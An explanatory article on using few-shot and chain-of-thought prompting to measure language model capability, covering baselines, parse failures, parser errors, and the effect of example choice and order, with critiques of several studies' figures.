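# Few-shot prompting as a way to measure what a language model can do, and how the result depends on the model's starting accuracy

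## What few-shot prompting is and what it is used to measure

Few-shot prompting means giving a language model, a program that takes in a text and writes what comes next, a few questions with their answers before asking it a new question of the same kind. This changes only the prompt, the text the model receives, and involves no retraining. People use the method to get better results from models, and researchers also use it to test them. They give a model the same set of questions with and without the solved examples, and treat the difference in score as evidence of what the model can do.

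An evaluator can ask a language model the same arithmetic question, word for word, in three ways. The question might be "A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 of them to make lunch and bought 6 more. How many does it have now?" The first prompt contains the question and perhaps a line of instruction. The second puts three other word problems before the question, each followed by only its answer. The third uses the same three problems, but each answer shows its working. For example, the working for one problem is that there are five tennis balls to start with, two cans of three make six more, and five plus six is eleven.

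A model's answer to a question can change with the solved example in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows an arithmetic question preceded by one solved problem. When the solved problem included only its answer, the model replied 27. When it included the working, the model wrote out its own working and reached the correct answer, 9. An evaluator who used only the first prompt would have recorded a failure.

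Scores on whole tests change in the same way. Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested the OpenAI model text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. With a plain prompt, the model got 10.4% of them right. With the sentence "Let's think step by step" added before each answer, and still no solved problems in the prompt, it got 40.7%. On MultiArith, another arithmetic set, the same sentence raised its score from 17.7% to 78.7%. Each score therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. It also depends on the program that extracts an answer from the model's text. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, found that their first such program had badly lowered one large model's scores, and they had to write another. If the program can't find an answer it can read, the question is marked wrong, which evaluators call a parse failure.

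### The terms

An example is a solved question placed in the prompt before the question to be answered. Papers also call it a shot, a demonstration or an exemplar. A k-shot prompt contains k examples, so the first apple prompt is zero-shot and the other two are three-shot. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Examples with worked solutions can elicit it, as can Kojima's one-sentence instruction.

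The baseline is a model's accuracy under the plain zero-shot prompt. The gain is its accuracy under the changed prompt minus the baseline, in percentage points. Kojima's gain on GSM8K is therefore 40.7 − 10.4 = 30.3 points. The same improvement sounds much larger when described as a near quadrupling of accuracy, so it matters which of the two a paper reports.

Capability means what a model can do on a task when asked in a way that brings the ability out. Elicitation is the effort to make a model show its capability in a test, through prompting, tools or further training. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous abilities. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from AISI, lists the usual methods: prompting the model to split a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, or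 running several copies of the model that criticise one another. Examples and chain of thought are among the easiest methods to use, since they only require changing the prompt.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task or that the prompt failed to bring the ability out, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, builds its elicitation guidelines around this distinction. It calls a failure "spurious" if it has little to do with ability and a small fix removes it. For example, the model might ignore the required answer format, refuse on ethical grounds, or never see the full task because a bug cut off the instructions. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept or loses track of information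 from earlier in a long text. As a rule of thumb, METR says an attentive person without expertise in the subject could spot and correct spurious failures of behaviour. METR describes these categories as informed guesses, which no experiment had confirmed when it published the guidelines.

A model's score can depend heavily on how it is tested. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a security test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of software flaws called buffer overflows. A different team then gave the same model a new scaffold, which is software that runs a model through a task in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The 5% was accurate for the first set-up but greatly underestimated what the model could do. Adding examples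 to a prompt is a much smaller change than a new scaffold, but a few-shot score can underestimate a model's ability in the same way.

The reasoning can be put in two lines. Write accuracy(m, a) for the share of questions that model m would get right, over endless questions of the same kind, under a way of asking a. Then

capability(m) = the highest accuracy(m, a) over all fair ways of asking

and so accuracy(m, a) ≤ capability(m) for every single a. "Fair" has to rule out prompts that give the answer away, or every model would be capable of everything. Any one prompt thus yields a floor under the capability. The top is another matter, because nobody can try all the ways of asking, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that no principled method exists for telling when elicitation has reached the best possible result.

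The lower bound applies to the model's true accuracy, and a measured score can be higher than that by luck. Blind guessing gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time. A model may also have seen the test questions during training and be reproducing the answers. And the bound covers only the task in the test, which may be narrower than the test's name suggests. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives the example of medical multiple-choice tests, where always guessing raises the score but would do harm in a clinic. Once the evaluator has accounted for guessing, memorization and chance, "this model can do at least this much" is a sound conclusion about questions like those in the test, but a weaker one about medicine or hacking in general.

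For safety work, underestimating a model's abilities is usually a worse mistake than overestimating them. Once a company releases a model to the public, users will try far more prompts than any evaluator did. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how someone outside the company could discover a new elicitation technique that works on a model already in use, suddenly giving users everywhere abilities that no safety test covered. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training would have. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI must use elicitation at least as good as the state of the art, and the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists prompt engineering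 among the measures.

### The GPT-3 result

Few-shot prompting became a standard method in 2020, when OpenAI presented GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and called the largest GPT-3. They tested each model with only an instruction, with one example, and with as many examples as it could take in at once, typically 10 to 100. Before 2020, getting a model to do well on a particular task usually meant training it further on thousands of solved cases, which is called fine-tuning. Brown, Mann and colleagues found that prompting sometimes worked nearly as well.

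The table gives the largest model's accuracy on six of the tests, in percent. The first three consist of factual questions that the model must answer without looking anything up. In LAMBADA, the model must supply the last word of a passage, and in the other two it must identify the right ending to a story or a set of instructions.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Gain, few-shot over zero-shot |
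|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | +6.9 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | +27.1 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | +15.3 |
| LAMBADA | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | +10.2 |
| StoryCloze | 83.2 | 84.7 | 87.7 | +4.5 |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | +0.4 |

The same model nearly triples its score on WebQuestions but barely improves on HellaSwag. The two largest gains are on the tasks with the two lowest baselines, 14.4 and 14.6, but one gain is nearly twice the other, so the baseline alone cannot explain the size of the gain.

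The best-known result is that, averaged over 42 tests, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size and few-shot accuracy rose faster. Brown and colleagues suggested that larger models are perhaps better at picking up a task from the prompt, but they warned against treating the average as a rigorous benchmark. The contrast was sharpest on LAMBADA, where the few-shot format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% and raised the largest model's by 10%. Two years later, Wei and colleagues reported a similar pattern for chain-of-thought prompting, which helped only models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense and scored lower than they did without it.

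Later studies often report the reverse, with examples helping weaker models more than stronger ones. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that worked examples helped old or very small models with mathematics but did not help stronger recent ones. Dwivedi and Soni had models sort news articles by topic and measured their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly assigned articles. A single example raised the score of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 0.525 to 0.865. Two examples lowered the score of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters from 0.907 to 0.635.

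Neither pattern is enough to establish a general rule, because the test itself can produce both. A model that starts at 95% can gain at most five percentage points, however good the examples are, and a model that can only guess may be too weak for any prompt to help. When the test has few questions, a baseline that is low by chance makes the next score look like an improvement.

### Base models, instruction-tuned models and reasoning models

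The early and late findings also disagree because the models were of different kinds. GPT-3 in 2020 was a base model, which has learned only to continue text, so it may well follow a French sentence with more French. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) write in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that such a model's output reflects all the ways a person might have continued the text, including ways the evaluator never intended. This affects scores on LAMBADA, because nothing in the passage indicates that the right answer is always one final word, and a base model also gives weight to longer continuations that are good English. Several fill-in-the-blank examples make the task clear, but one is apparently too few, since one-shot accuracy in that format was below zero-shot accuracy for every model size.

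A clearer zero-shot prompt can also show a base model what the task is. Reynolds and McDonell ran the GPT-3 paper's French-to-English translation test on the version they believed to have 13 billion parameters. With OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, it scored 18.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. With a zero-shot prompt that only labelled the two lines "French:" and "English:", it scored 33.3, higher than the 27.9 it reached with ten examples in OpenAI's format. Adding one example to the label prompt lowered the score to 27.6. They concluded that the original baselines had been far too low, and that examples mostly point the model to a task it has already learned. This is only one task, and OpenAI's own score with 64 examples, 38.3, was higher than any they got. Still, the result shows that part of a measured gain from examples can come from a poor zero-shot prompt.

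An instruction-tuned model has had further training in following requests. It usually recognises the task from a plain sentence, so examples help less. Cheng and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models and found that, with the stronger ones, examples mainly determined the format of the answer. Their models differed from those tested in 2020 in both type of training and strength, so comparing the two sets of results cannot isolate the effect of strength.

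A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, is trained to write a long chain of thought without being asked. Its plain zero-shot score already includes the reasoning that an evaluator would have to request from an older model, so zero-shot baselines for the two kinds of model can measure different things.

### The order of the work

These points suggest an order for running such a measurement. The evaluator first settles the wording of the prompt and the method for reading answers, then measures the baseline before adding any examples, because a baseline ten points too low makes the gain ten points too high. The examples come next, and chain of thought follows as a separate step, to separate the effect of showing solved questions from the effect of writing out reasoning. Comparing gains between models makes sense only after these steps, and the comparison has to allow for how much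 room each model had above its baseline. The number of questions the test needs depends on the size of the difference that matters. The evaluator should work out that number before paying for the full run, and a pilot study, which AISI's checklist includes, can supply the rough figures. The evaluator chooses the final prompt last, using questions kept apart from those that produce the published score. Brown and colleagues did this in 2020 where they had the data, trying a few numbers of examples on one set of questions and running the best on another.

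## Measuring the baseline before adding examples

The zero-shot instruction should name the task, the permitted answers and their format. Every later prompt should repeat it word for word, so that only the examples change. In their study of news articles, Dwivedi and Soni used an instruction that listed four categories (World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology) and ended "Respond with only the category name." Their few-shot prompts kept those words and added labelled articles after them. An evaluator who wants to try several wordings should do so before adding any examples, and on questions outside the test, since Reynolds and McDonell found that changing the labels in a zero-shot prompt could raise the score more than ten examples did.

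### Guessing, output length and raw outputs

The next figure to find is the score a model would get by guessing. On a multiple-choice test, this is one divided by the number of options, averaged over the questions if that number varies. If the categories are uneven, a model can score slightly higher by always choosing the most common one. Sports made up 58 of Dwivedi and Soni's 200 articles, so a model that always answered "Sports" would be right 29% of the time rather than 25%. A baseline below the guessing score usually means something is wrong with the set-up. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of how models cope with compressed text, reports scores below guessing for Qwen3.5-9B on three multiple-choice tests, and its check of the program that read the answers did not explain them.

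The evaluator also has to set a limit on answer length, measured in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. If the limit is too tight, the output ends before the model reaches its answer and counts as a parse failure. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) reports almost no unreadable outputs in most of its settings, but one model with 8 billion parameters produced many on the MathArena problems when it had only 128 to 512 tokens for its reasoning. A tight limit can also make accuracy rise with examples only because examples with one-word answers lead the model to skip the long explanations that would otherwise hit the limit. Counting the outputs that reach the limit in each condition helps detect this.

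Before trusting a parser, the program that extracts answers from a model's outputs, someone should compare a sample of raw outputs with the answers it extracted. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found that a widely available parser for arithmetic questions in several languages treats every full stop as a decimal point, so it converts the German "1.000", which means one thousand, to 1. In *ABCD* (2026), the main pattern found an answer in over 95% of outputs from most models but in only 70–80% from two DeepSeek models, mainly because those two models' outputs left out spaces. A parser that works on one model may fail on another, so the sample should include outputs from every model, with and without examples.

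Even a small sample can be useful. *LogicSkills* (2026) used a language model to extract answers and had GPT-4o check 100 of the extractions. GPT-4o flagged five. A person then read those five and ten others, and found one clear error and one doubtful case. The clear error occurred because the tested model had changed its answer partway through and the extractor had kept the old one.

### Separating readable answers from right ones

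When unreadable outputs count as wrong, a score is the product of two quantities:

accuracy = r × c

Here r is the share of outputs with a readable answer, and c is the accuracy among those answers. The formula holds because, if a test has N questions, R readable answers and K correct answers among those, then K/N = (R/N) × (K/R).

Suppose a model answers 200 questions without examples. The parser can read 120 of the outputs, and 96 of those are right, so r is 60%, c is 80% and accuracy is 48%. The evaluator then adds one example, which shows the model how to lay out its answer. The parser can now read 195 outputs, of which 156 are right. Accuracy has risen 30 points to 78%, but c is still 80%, so the example may have taught the model nothing about the subject.

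When both quantities change, the evaluator can split the gain, writing 0 for the baseline and 1 for the new prompt:

gain = (r₁ − r₀) × c₀ + r₁ × (c₁ − c₀)

The first term is the part from more readable answers, and the second is the part from better ones. In the example above, they are 30 points and zero.

This split has a weakness because the readable answers may not be a random subset. A model might answer easy questions in a word and ramble on hard ones until it hits the length limit. The readable answers would then come mostly from easy questions, and c would overstate the model's accuracy. Suppose the model could correctly answer only 40 of the 80 questions above that produced unreadable outputs. Its true baseline would be 136 out of 200, or 68%, and the example would have improved its accuracy by at least ten points, which the unchanged 80% does not show.

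If nobody checks the 80 unreadable outputs, the evaluator can only place the true baseline between 48% and 88%, because anywhere from 0 to 80 of them could be right. With the example, only five outputs are unreadable, and the range is 78% to 80.5%. The true change could therefore be anything from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 32.5. Reading the 80 outputs by hand would narrow this range a great deal and is not much work.

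Published studies treat unreadable outputs in different ways, which changes the measured baseline. Counting them as wrong gives the invented model a baseline of 48%. Replacing them with a random choice, as *ABCD* does, would give 58% with four options, and leaving them out gives 80%. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) left out 17% of responses on average because its patterns could not extract an answer or a stated level of confidence, even though some of those responses contained the right answer. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) also left out unreadable outputs, after a manual check of 500 outputs found only 1.3% unreadable. The reason given was that these were genuine faults of the model, such as contradictory answers or one character repeated endlessly. That seems to be a reason to count them as wrong, though at 1.3% the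 choice hardly affects the score.

A published result should therefore give the parse-failure rate beside the accuracy, for the baseline and for every other prompt. This is not yet routine. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide until March 2026, describes consistent practices for such testing as only beginning to emerge. *CAVEWOMAN* also withholds any accuracy gain where fewer than 95% of the baseline outputs could be parsed. This applied to 45 of its 80 combinations of model, test and condition. In the worst case, the parser could read only 3.7% of a Sonnet model's baseline answers, and compressing the text appeared to improve the model's accuracy by five points.

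### The news-sorting study

A July 2026 study by Dwivedi and Soni shows how much results can depend on the parser. They gave five models 200 articles from AG News, a standard set of news stories, with zero, one, two, three, five or eight examples, and allowed 20 tokens for each answer.

They scored the models with F1, which combines two quantities for each category. Precision (P) is the share of articles the model put in the category that belong there. Recall (R) is the share of articles belonging there that the model put there. Then

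F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and the reported score is the plain average over the four categories. The average punishes a model for neglecting a category. Always answering "Sports" would earn 29% accuracy but an F1 of only 0.11, because the other three categories would each score zero.

| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
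| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

The last row comes from their second parser. With the first one, the 70B model's score at five examples was 0.256 instead of 0.785, because the parser couldn't read 76% of the model's outputs. Adding five examples would have appeared to lower F1 by 54 points (on a scale of 100), compared with 12 points under the second parser.

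We can check with simple arithmetic whether parse failures on that scale would lower the score that much. An unreadable output lowers recall but not precision, because it doesn't assign the article to any category. If failures and mistakes are spread evenly across the categories, precision is c, recall is r × c, and F1 is 2rc / (1 + r). The "expected" column below uses the second parser's score as c.

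| Examples | Unreadable, first parser | F1, first parser | Expected F1 | F1, second parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.78 |

The expected scores are all within five points of the reported ones, so the parse failures are enough to explain the first parser's low scores, and the size of the scoring effect is believable.

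The explanation for those failures is much less believable. Dwivedi and Soni say that more examples made the model wordier, and that the first parser could not find a category name inside a sentence. They quote an output that supposedly caused this problem, a long sentence ending "I would classify this as: World". But the parser printed in the paper searches the whole text for each category name, ignoring capital letters, so it would have found "World" in that sentence.

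The experiment as described also could not have produced the sentence. Nineteen words and three punctuation marks come before the label, so a 20-token limit would have cut the output off before "World" appeared, leaving no label for a parser to recover.

The difference between the two printed parsers can't account for the change either. The second parser can find names that the first misses only when the model writes a variant of "Science/Technology", such as one with a space instead of the slash. At five examples, 148 outputs went from unreadable to readable, but only 51 of the 200 articles were in the Science/Technology category. The first set of scores probably came from a different program than the one in the paper, or else something other than the parser changed between the two sets. A stored sample of the raw outputs would show which, and Dwivedi and Soni recommend keeping one.

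They also argue that the 70B model's low score at two examples must reflect a genuine loss of accuracy, since the second parser left nothing unreadable there. This doesn't follow, because a parser can extract the wrong answer. The second parser takes the first category name in a response, so it would file "This World Cup report belongs in Sports" under World. If examples made the model wordier, as the paper claims, such misreadings could explain part of the fall. Two examples can also show at most two of the four categories, which may have skewed the model's answers. Dwivedi and Soni propose instead that a few examples lead the model to reason about the examples, and that more of them return it to short answers. They didn't test this, but list an experiment as future work.

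The large gain of Llama 3.1 8B is just as hard to interpret. The paper attributes it to format, on the view that the model could already sort the articles but needed one example to show it how to reply. This may well be right, but the paper gives no parse-failure rate for this model. By the formula above, making the outputs readable would explain the whole gain from one example if about 56% of the zero-shot outputs were unreadable, and none of it if all of them were readable.

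For the same model, the paper reports a Cohen's d of 10.98 between zero and two examples. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results spread. If each article is scored right or wrong, and a share p is right, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Treating the F1 scores as shares of right answers gives standard deviations of 0.50 without examples and 0.34 with two, or 0.43 when pooled. Dividing the F1 difference of 0.341 by 0.43 gives a d of about 0.8, which is still a large effect but far smaller than the reported 10.98.

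Dwivedi and Soni attribute the extreme value to the model failing so consistently at zero examples that its scores barely varied. But right-or-wrong scores vary most when about half of them are right, and 0.525 is close to that point. They seem to have divided the difference of 0.341 by something like the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that endless similar articles would give. The standard error here is roughly 0.03, which gives a ratio of about 11. That kind of ratio grows with the number of articles, so it doesn't measure the size of an effect. The paper's d of 1.70 for Gemini has the same problem. It counts as "very large" on the paper's own scale, although Gemini's gain was not statistically significant in the study's test.

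The remaining finding is a useful warning about scoring, though it comes from one model on one set of 200 articles. The choice of parser changed that model's score by 53 points, more than any number of examples did for any of the five models.

### Comparing the parser with a human grader

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, provides better-documented evidence for scoring effects. Its appendix compares pattern matching with human grading for three other models. The prompts asked each model to finish with "the answer is X", and a person graded 100 answers per model on each of four tests. The table shows the percentage of answers marked right on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on the GSM8K word problems.

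| Model | MMLU, pattern | MMLU, human | GSM8K, pattern | GSM8K, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 89 | 57 | 92 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 79 | 85 | 59 | 90 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80 | 80 | 82 | 93 |

On MMLU, Gemma scores slightly higher than Qwen when the pattern grades the answers, but lower when the human does. This reversal depends on a handful of questions, so it shouldn't be given much weight. The GSM8K gaps are far too big to discount for that reason. The patterns missed answers that the models had put in bold or in a box, so an example showing the plain layout could in principle have raised Llama's score by 35 points without improving its arithmetic.

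In the report, three language models also graded the same answers. Their average came within two points of the human grader's figure for every model on every test. Grading with a language model costs more than matching a pattern, and the grades need to be checked against a sample graded by a human, but they don't depend on the answer's layout.

For base models, which often ignore formatting instructions, *EuroLLM-22B* appends each option to the question in turn and selects the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. This avoids parse failures, but it tests the model differently from scoring written answers, so an evaluator should not use one method for the baseline and the other for the few-shot prompt.

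A low parse-failure rate does not show that a parser scores answers correctly. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, tested 36 models on 15 tasks and separated the points lost to unreadable answers from those lost when the program compared a readable answer with the correct one. For the 70B Llama 3 model on mathematics, unreadable answers accounted for 29.0 of the 30.4 points lost. For Qwen 3 32B on multiple-choice questions, they accounted for only 0.5 of 23.8, because the program found nearly all of the model's answers but marked many correct ones wrong. Such losses often came from wordy answers that followed the requested format but did not exactly match the stored answer.

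These losses are included in c, where they look like ignorance, and an example with a short answer can remove them just as it removes parse failures. Regrading only the unreadable outputs corrects few of them. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues regraded those outputs with a small model trained for grading, agreement with the reference grades on multiple-choice questions rose from 88.8% to 90.5%, compared with 97.7% when the same model graded every output. An evaluator who uses a judge should therefore have it grade all the outputs, both with and without examples.

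## Choosing the examples

A solved question in a prompt can raise a model's score in three ways. It can show how to lay out the answer, make clear which familiar task the prompt is about, or supply information that the model lacks. Each has different implications for what the model can do, so an evaluator who wants to interpret a gain has to find out which of them produced it.

### What an example can contribute

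Examples that show the answer format help models whose correct answers the parser would otherwise miss. Base models and tuned models that write long answers should gain most. If the format is all that matters, examples from an unrelated task with answers in the same form should help just as much. To check this, someone testing news classification could use a few questions about the colours of objects, each with a one-word answer.

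Examples that identify the task help a model that has the ability but can't infer the task from the rest of the prompt. Base models are again the ones likely to benefit. The control is random labels, where the evaluator keeps the example texts and the set of possible answers but pairs them at random. The examples still show the kinds of text and answer to expect, but not which answer belongs to which text. If the score stays about the same, the model could already match texts to answers.

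Examples that supply new information can help even a strong model. For instance, a company might sort complaints into categories A to D by an internal rule that a model could not learn from general training. Stronger models may gain more from such examples, because they are probably better at working out a rule from a few cases. To isolate this effect, the evaluator invents a rule for the test, so that no model can have seen it before, and compares accuracy when the examples have correct labels with accuracy when the labels are random.

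On an ordinary test, an evaluator can run the controls side by side. The scores in this table are invented.

| Prompt | What the examples show | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | Nothing | 50% |
| Examples from another task | Layout | 65% |
| Real texts, random labels | Layout, kind of text, possible answers | 75% |
| Real texts, correct labels | All of that, and which answer fits which text | 78% |

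Here 15 points of the gain come from layout, 10 from recognising the task and 3 from pairing each input with its correct label. The split is rough because random labels can also mislead a model, in which case 3 points is an overestimate.

### Evidence that examples mostly identify the task

The translation test by Reynolds and McDonell gave an early reason to think that examples add little once the task is clear. When the prompt only labelled the two languages, ten examples raised their larger model's score by 0.1 BLEU points and a smaller model's from 23.5 to 24.1. Replacing the examples with a sentence about a masterful French translator gave the smaller model 26.5, its best score in any of their own runs. In the outputs, they found that a single example could do harm because the model carried its content into the next answer, as if both belonged to one story.

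Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested random labels on a much larger scale in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave 16 examples at a time to six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. All 26 datasets involved choosing among given answers, such as whether a text contains hate speech. Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered the score by an average of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

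With two categories, about half of all random labels will be correct. Min and colleagues therefore also tried examples in which every label was wrong. In three of the four cases they describe, the models kept 92% to 100% of the gain from correct examples. In the fourth, the model GPT-J lost nearly ten points on classification but still did better than with no examples.

Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. Examples that contained only texts, or only labels, were about as useful as no examples.

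Labels still matter. Three of the twelve combinations of model and method scored little better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, and bad labels can hardly lower a score that is already near chance. This must make the average drop look smaller. GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on one set of financial phrases, and later work that Min and colleagues cite found that reversing the labels lowered classification scores substantially. The tasks were also standard ones that had probably appeared in some form in the models' training data. Correct labels take an evaluator very little effort to provide, so there is no reason to use anything else outside a control run.

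Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offered a theory of why this happens. They treat the examples as evidence about which task, among those in the training text, the prompt comes from. With a limited number of tasks, the probability of an answer is

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

where the sum runs over all the tasks. Each example shifts the second factor towards the tasks that make it likely. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the prompt asks for the intended task, and each example is four times as likely under that task as under the alternatives. The probability of the intended task then goes from 10% to 31%, 64%, 88% and 97% over four examples. If the instruction had already put it at 90%, one example would take it to 97% and later ones would have almost nothing to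 add. So a low baseline goes with a large gain if the model had misread the task, but not if it can't do the task.

The proof assumes the model has learned its training distribution perfectly. Ordinary text rarely jumps from one person's biography to another's, as a prompt made of separate examples does, so the proof also requires each example to provide more evidence about the task than the join between examples takes away. Longer examples provide more evidence. Xie and colleagues then trained small models on about ten million tokens of artificial text generated from five hidden patterns. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but the models failed on patterns absent from their training. In some settings, a few examples did worse than none, and accuracy recovered as more were added.

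The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reports that later researchers relaxed several of these assumptions. But *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence against the theory from work in which language models broke a mathematical condition that a Bayesian learner must meet when the order of the data carries no information. The theory still helps us think about which examples are informative, even if it doesn't describe exactly what a model computes.

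### Examples that supply missing information

Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, built a task in which the examples had to provide new information. Letters stood for quantities linked in a chain by simple sums, such as B being A plus 1. The training text contained only short pieces of each chain, mixed with irrelevant letters, and the test asked for the whole chain. Without examples, the models computed each value correctly when given the right preceding steps, but almost never produced the letters in the right order. With worked examples that showed the order, accuracy on the whole chain rose sharply.

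The improvement levelled off or reversed after the first example. Yin and Wang suggest this happened because longer prompts looked less and less like the training text. The models were tiny and trained on documents in which copying the order of earlier sequences helped, so the experiment shows that examples can supply missing information but gives little evidence of how often they do so in ordinary tests.

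### Base models with examples and tuned models without

If examples mainly tell a model what the task is, instruction tuning should make many of them redundant. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) provide a way to check this in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*. They tuned Llama 2 13B on 20,000 samples from 37 tasks and tested it without examples, then compared its results with those of the untuned base model given correct examples. The table shows accuracy in percent on five of their 21 tests, using lenient answer matching.

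| Test | In the tuning data | Guessing | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | No | 50 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| SocialIQA | No | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| BoolQ | Yes | 50 | 41.8 | 65.1 | 82.3 |
| SNLI | Yes | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | No | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |

On StoryCloze and SocialIQA, examples and tuning each raised the model's score from near chance to about the same level, as we would expect if their effects overlap. But on SNLI, tuning on thousands of samples, some from SNLI itself, taught the model something that a few examples did not. Neither method helped with tracking objects.

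Bigoulaeva and colleagues rely mainly on a significant correlation between the two sets of scores across tasks. This is weaker evidence than the matching scores on StoryCloze, because almost any two models will do better on easy tasks than on hard ones. Their other conclusion, that a model's pretraining limits what tuning can achieve, may be true, but one round of tuning on 20,000 samples is limited evidence for it.

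The gain from examples is measured against different baselines in base and tuned models. On StoryCloze, examples would raise the base model's score by 31 points. The tuned model's zero-shot score already includes about the same 31 points, so its gain could be close to zero even though it is just as good at the task.

### How much the choice and order matter

The same four examples can give very different scores depending on their order. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They drew ten sets of four examples and tested each set in all 24 orders. Reordering alone could change accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

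"Calibrate Before Use" traces much of the variation in accuracy between prompts to the model's tendency to repeat answers from the prompt, particularly the most common and most recent ones. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. The same tendency explains why one example can be worse than none. On DBPedia, which has 14 categories, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, and the model often repeated that example's category.

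No order of the examples is good for every model. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) ranked the 24 possible orders of four examples by accuracy in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*. The rankings for GPT-3 models with 2.7 and 175 billion parameters had a correlation of only 0.05. One order scored 88.7% on a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 51.6% on the next size down. On some tasks, accuracy varied less in larger models. The largest GPT-3 had a standard deviation of 0.6 points across prompts on film reviews, but 7.3 points when it had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones.

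Newer models seem to be steadier. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, combined ten sets of examples with ten orders and scored each combination on 500 questions. Changing the order gave a standard deviation of 2.0 points on average, and changing the examples gave 2.3. The choice of examples mattered more on the mathematics sets. With a standard deviation of two points, the best and worst of 24 orders would typically differ by about eight points. The difference in the film-review experiment was 39 points, though that was an extreme case.

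Some of those two points are due to chance. If two equally good orders gave different results on a tenth of the 500 questions, their scores would typically differ by 1.4 points. The prompts also contained at least eight examples, so the smaller spread may not be due entirely to better models. The study covered open models up to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5-nano, but the largest commercial models could behave differently.

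Li and colleagues also searched for good orders for the examples. About 250 labelled questions were enough to find one nearly as good as the best of 128. However, the best order for GSM8K was no better than average on MATH, another mathematics set, and vice versa. An evaluator who wants a fair estimate can avoid the search by averaging over several random orders.

### Building the set

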